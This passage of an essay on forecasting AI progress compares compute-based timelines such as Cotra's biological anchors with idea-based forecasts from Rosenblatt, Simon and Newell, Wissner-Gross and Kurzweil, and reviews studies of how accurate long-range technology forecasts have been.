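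Crox based the lower requirement on a judgement that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes about a million times as much effective compute. Crox estimated the effective compute of the 2024 systems and extrapolated from there. He acknowledged that the 2.5 per cent was hard to support with data. Still, this approach partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because it starts from what existing systems can do and needs no comparison with brains or worms.

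Crox's figure is close to Cotra's median for short horizons, 10³² FLOP. Alexander considers the shortest horizons ruled out, because by early 2026 AI could already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But Cotra's effective horizon concerns training, not the length of the tasks a model can do. Developers trained these models mainly to predict the next token, a task with a very short horizon, and the models then learned to do work lasting hours with relatively little extra training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, took far less compute than its pretraining. Cotra had reported that several researchers thought it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training compute. Later evidence supports that idea and suggests that she should have given the short-horizon comparison a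 weight of more than 20 per cent.

A lower requirement could have produced an early date even with Cotra's slow growth rate of two and a half times a year. Moving the date from 2050 to 2032 at that rate would take a requirement about ten million times smaller, roughly the gap between her overall median and the lifetime comparison. At least one forecaster kept her other inputs, substituted a lower range of requirements and got a median of about 2030. An early arrival would not by itself show whether Cotra had underestimated growth or overestimated the requirement, since either error could produce the same date.

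Transformative AI had not arrived by late 2026, so all these verdicts also rely on comparing the model with later forecasts. Yudkowsky made few numerical predictions that could be scored. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

### The inputs in late 2026

Growth in spending has not slowed the way Cotra expected. She assumed that spending would grow 1.4-fold a year after 2025, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include experiments and serving customers, so spending on the largest training runs may be growing more slowly.

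If it keeps pace and chip prices fall as Cotra assumed, physical compute will grow fourfold or fivefold a year. With algorithms improving 3.0-fold a year, effective compute will grow 12-fold to 16-fold a year. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth would have covered 6.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude by the end of 2026. The remaining 5.8 would take about five more years, which puts the date at about 2032 if Cotra's requirement is right, or around 2029 with Crox's lower one.

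Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Cotra's limit for a single training run, 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy, is now about $300 billion. At fourfold growth, Anthropic's entire compute budget would pass that in about a year and a half. If spending then stayed level while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, the 2032 date would slip to about 2035. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because some of it depends on growing compute. If it fell to the 1.3 times a year that Cotra assumed in 2020, the date would slip to the mid-2040s.

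## How forecasts based on inputs compare with forecasts based on ideas

Cotra based her forecast on compute, but other forecasters have thought data was the input to track. Alexander Wissner-Gross argued this in his 2016 Edge essay by working out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six well-known advances.

| Advance | Year | Age of the algorithm (years) | Age of the dataset (years) |
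|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects in photographs | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

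Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms for future breakthroughs might already be published, and that better datasets could bring breakthroughs ten times sooner than work on algorithms alone.

The averages depend on how he dated each item. He dated algorithms from their first publication, although five of the six programs used a later variant. He often dated datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents were one year old by his count, but they included Wikipedia, which began in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971. GoogLeNet also used ReLU and dropout, which were no older than its ImageNet data.

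Whether GPT-3's algorithm or its dataset is older depends on what is counted as each. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, the Transformer was three years old and Common Crawl, which began collecting pages in 2008, was twelve. But backpropagation, which GPT-3 also uses, was more than thirty years old, and the newest pages in the training text were about one year old.

The datasets would probably be recent even if data were not the limit. If a new collection appeared every five years and researchers always used the latest one, their data would be two and a half years old on average, which is close to his figure of 2.7.

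Subtracting each age in the algorithm column from the year of the advance dates all six algorithms to between 1983 and 1992, so the ages rise down the table mainly because the advances came later. A shortage of compute would produce the same pattern, since by Moravec's figures the computing power available to a typical AI program began to rise only in the 1990s.

Compute or tools explain two of the six cases better than data does. Deep Blue used its 700,000 grandmaster games to help choose opening moves, but most of its strength came from special chips that searched positions. The Atari "dataset" was software for running old video games, and DeepMind's program produced its own training data by playing them.

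### What happened to the 2016 forecast

Wissner-Gross had forecast that, given the right data, machines might soon pass exams, write long creative works or pass the Turing test. There is no agreed test for long creative works, but there are results for the other two. In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam for American lawyers. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a five-minute version of the Turing test. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

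He was therefore roughly right about exams and several years too early about the Turing test. He was wrong that existing algorithms and hardware would be enough. All three systems used the Transformer, which appeared the year after his essay. If compute budgets grew fourfold a year, they were about 16,000 times as large in 2023 as in 2016. The models also learned mostly from general web text, not from the specialised collections of exams and conversations he had in mind.

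### The record of technology forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked a much larger sample of forecasts about technology in general. The sample had 310 forecasts whose outcomes the team could verify, according to the trade site New Space Economy. Of the nine attributes the team tested, only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods did better than the rest, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

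*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would count as successful if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones.

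In 2012, Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work to 1,055 verified forecasts. The blog post *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* summarises the results. Forecasts from numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. Mullins found no combination of attributes that predicted whether a given forecast would be accurate.

The foundation Open Philanthropy then commissioned a third study, limited to forecasts at least ten years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to population, and verified 435 of them. The table covers the five main methods after she removed a few extreme errors.

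| Method | Forecasts | Came true close enough to the predicted date | Came true at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Describing trends in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |
| Random guess | | 21% | |

These figures seem to favour forecasters who track measurable quantities. However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. It was an odd report to represent all experts, since some of its predictions described things that seemed to exist already. For instance, it predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

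Documents that used the same method also differed widely in accuracy. Among those that extended numerical trends, a NASA report was right 68 per cent of the time and a United Nations report on agriculture only 20 per cent. That gap is larger than the one between trend-based and expert forecasts, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the document's author and subject.

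Mullins's test doesn't show that experts' forecasts were more accurate than uninformed guesses, although she concluded that every method was. The experts' accuracy was 17 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for guessing, and the test showed only that this difference could be due to chance.

Fye and colleagues had also concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. They based this on the number of expert forecasts that eventually came true. In the 2018 study, experts were worst at predicting both. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, so this result is weak evidence against the earlier conclusion, but it does show that the conclusion is not well established.

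Open Philanthropy found further faults in the scoring after the study was finished. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One document from 1978 predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, but the forecast counted as a failure because the share had reached 55 per cent in 1985, just outside the permitted range of dates. Other forecasts, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, gave no date of first occurrence to test. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

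Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why other collections of old forecasts are hard to learn from too. Many forecasts are vague and few give probabilities. Usually no simple method exists to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard they were to get right. People who extend trends may succeed more often partly because they choose subjects that change steadily.

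Computing has changed more steadily than most fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this accuracy to trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967.

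The lists of coming breakthroughs in the magazine MIT Technology Review are the nearest thing to a systematic sample of idea-based forecasts. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that only four of 40 predicted breakthroughs passed $10 billion in sales. That standard is much harder to meet than the one applied to the 1967 forecasts, since a technology can work well without reaching $10 billion in sales.

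### From a trend to what it makes possible

Even a perfect record of predicting trends would support only part of an input-based forecast. A forecaster who uses a predicted price of computing to estimate when an AI advance will happen must also say how much computing the advance needs and whether anything else it needs is missing. A United Nations forecast of how many people will live in cities doesn't require these further judgments, because it predicts only the number.

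Kott and Perconti distinguish forecasts of a component, of a complete system, and of what the system will let its user do. In AI, the component could be a chip, the system a trained model, and the use translating a novel or loading a dishwasher. The trends Albright describes are strongest for chips.

The date is sensitive to errors in the requirement:

error in years = log(error in the requirement) / log(yearly growth of the input)

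If a task needs 1,000 times as much compute as the forecaster thought, the forecast is 15 years early when compute grows tenfold every five years, and five years early when it grows fourfold every year. Knowing the growth rate exactly does not reduce either error.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that an expert may use Moore's law to work out when computers will reach a certain speed, but everyone else still has to trust the expert's opinion that this speed is enough for AI. Most input-based forecasts therefore contain a judgement much like the one in an idea-based forecast.

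An input can also arrive later than forecast. In 2023 the yearly State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report's *Predictions* page, where the team reviews its own record, lists this as a miss after one year, although the prediction later came true.

Trends give little warning of sudden changes. A National Academies report on disruptive technologies cautions that forecasters who rely only on historical data expect too much gradual improvement and can be caught by surprise. A forecaster who extrapolated from the performance of LSTMs in 2016 would not have predicted the Transformer.

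### Models and expert judgement

Armstrong and colleagues think forecasters should prefer models to unaided judgement. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. When dates after 2100 were excluded, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predicted dates showed no sign of converging.

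Their explanation is that experts judge well when they do the same kind of task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict the arrival of AI have neither advantage. If a model breaks the problem into parts, others can check at least some of them. This is a good reason to use models, but it comes mainly from research on experts in other fields. The 95 predictions show that expertise did not help much, but they do not show that models would have done better.

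The same paper looks at Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which relied on trends in computing. Nine volunteers judged 172 of its statements about 2009 and rated 42 per cent of them true or weakly true, counting anything that had happened by 2011. Armstrong's group considers this impressive for such specific statements. It credits the trends more than Kurzweil's judgement, because assessments he commissioned himself gave him much higher scores, 102 out of 108 or 127 out of 147.

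Forecasts that rely on trends can still be inaccurate. The programmer Dan Luu scored several futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, although Kaku also relied on exponential progress. Different people scored the two men by different rules, so the gap between 42 and 3 per cent does not fairly measure their skill.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that forecasters test a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well because it came from the work of many engineers and survived changes of technology. ImageNet would do badly because it depended on Li persisting with a project that colleagues advised against, and on a website that had existed for only a couple of years. By this test, forecasters can rely more on a trend in chip prices than on the arrival of a particular dataset.

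A 2014 paper uses "grind" for progress that comes from applying more work and resources, and "insight" for progress that needs an unexpected idea. Grind is easier to predict. The paper's example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and was still unproven in 2014. The two kinds of progress are less separate than they looked then. In 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, so more compute and better models can also help to produce insights. But nobody in 2014 could have calculated how much compute that proof would take, or predicted its date from a trend in chip prices.

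### Two forecasts from 1958

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. In the demonstration, a computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from those marked on the right after about 50 attempts. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence, and later versions to recognise people and instantly translate speech. The Navy planned to spend about a year and $100,000 building a machine that could read and write.

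The forecast was based on the learning method and included no estimate of how large a network or how many examples these tasks would need. The first purpose-built perceptron had 400 light sensors, while AlexNet took in about 150,000 numbers for each photograph. Neural networks could recognise faces and translate speech by the mid-2010s, but these networks had many layers and used backpropagation, so the perceptron had lacked an idea as well as compute and data.

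The same year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The last two predictions are hard to score. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late.

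Simon and Newell were right that a computer could do it, and chess programmers already had a sound method. What they lacked was speed. By the early 1980s, somebody could have estimated how much. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had played versions of his chess program Belle against each other and found that looking one move further ahead, counting each player's moves separately, added roughly 200 points to its rating. Belle was then rated at about 2,200, and Kasparov later reached about 2,800, so the gap was three moves. Each extra move takes about six times as much searching:

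6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed

If computers doubled in speed every 18 months to two years, they would take about 12 to 15 years from 1983 to become fast enough to beat the world chess champion, giving a date between 1995 and 1998. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion by 1998.

The estimate was accurate partly by luck. The gain from each extra move shrinks as programs search deeper, and Deep Blue was more than 1,000 times as fast as Belle. But special chips raised Deep Blue's speed faster than the general trend, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Good assumptions are also easier to choose when the answer is known.

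### The forecasts side by side

The next table sets these forecasts beside others from the history of AI.

| Forecast | What the forecaster tracked | Did the input arrive on time? | Did the result follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, Turing: a program does well in the imitation game by about 2000 | Storage | Yes | More than 20 years late |
| 1958, Rosenblatt and the Navy: a machine reads and writes in about a year | No input | – | Decades late |
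| 1958, Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion by 1968 | No input | – | 29 years late |
| 1976, Moravec: human equivalence within reach by about 1986 | Price of computing | Up to 18 years late | Not by 1986 |
| 1982, ICOT: fast inference makes translation and other AI programs possible | Inferences a second | About a year late | No |
| 1980s, Lenat: Cyc starts learning from text in the mid-1990s | Number of axioms | Roughly | No |
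| 1990, Kurzweil: a computer beats the chess champion by 1998 | Speed of computers | Yes | Yes, in 1997 |
| 1993, Cortes and colleagues: a larger LeNet makes less than half as many errors | Training digits | Yes | Yes |
| 1998, Moravec: human-level hardware in a home computer before 2030 | Price of computing | Yes, for speed but not memory | Partly, with far larger computers for training |
| 2012, AlexNet's creators: results improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets | GPUs and datasets, with no amounts or dates | Faster GPUs did | Yes, but better algorithms produced most of the early gain |
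| 2014, Baydin and Pearlmutter: automatic differentiation is very useful to machine learning | No input | – | Yes, within a few years |
| 2016, Wissner-Gross: machines pass exams in a few years | Datasets, with no sizes or dates | Impossible to score | Yes, with a new algorithm and more compute |
| 2020, Cotra: even odds of affordable transformative AI by about 2050 | Effective compute | Ahead of forecast | Not by late 2026 |
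| 2025, Goldberg: general-purpose robots need far more robot data | Years of robot data | Still far short | Robots improved sooner than the gap suggested |

The inputs arrived on time more often than the results did. Turing, ICOT and Lenat all got roughly the amount of input they had asked for, but the results did not follow on schedule. In the two clearest successes, the forecasts by Kurzweil and by Cortes and colleagues, a method already worked and people had measured how much it improved with more input.

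This is a small, hand-picked sample, so the proportions in it mean little. Most of these forecasts are well known because they were strikingly right or wrong. The two from 1958 are famous failures, and a fairer selection would include more modest idea-based forecasts like Baydin and Pearlmutter's. The forecasts also differ in difficulty. Cortes and colleagues looked a few weeks ahead to the result of one training run, while Cotra looked decades ahead to a system nobody had built.

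### The hindsight problem

The input that limited progress is much easier to identify after an advance than before it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people tend to see past events as inevitable and misremember their own predictions as correct. They recommend judging an old forecast only by what its author could have known at the time.

In the 1980s, ICOT, Lenat and Hillis each got funding to supply a different input that they thought AI lacked. Hillis's parallel computer was closest to what neural networks later needed, but an observer comparing the three projects in 1990 would have had little reason to choose it.

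GPUs and labelled photographs now seem like the obvious missing inputs for AlexNet, but in 2011 CUDA looked like a failure and ImageNet had brought only small gains.

The most useful early sign that an idea would pay off was steady improvement as an input grew. Cortes and colleagues had a curve showing this for digits in 1993, Thompson had one for chess, and Banko and Brill had one for text in 2001, but nobody published one for Cyc.

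Observers could also have looked at which resources researchers were short of. LeCun's shared weights and Cireşan's distorted digits both compensated for a shortage of data, and Krizhevsky's use of two graphics cards for one network pointed to a shortage of memory. These details were in the published papers, and observers could have interpreted them without knowing what would later succeed.

These signs can mislead too. Google's word-counting models also improved steadily with more text. That trend correctly showed that more text would help translation, but not that neural networks would eventually replace the models. Early results can also be too discouraging, as when Coates and colleagues found no gain from a network six times as large, although larger networks later did very well with labelled images and better methods.

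A fair comparison would require people to write down both kinds of forecast in advance, for the same results, with dates and probabilities. It would also have to include methods that later failed. Muehlhauser points out that the main difficulty with such experiments is that forecasts ten or more years ahead take at least ten years to check.
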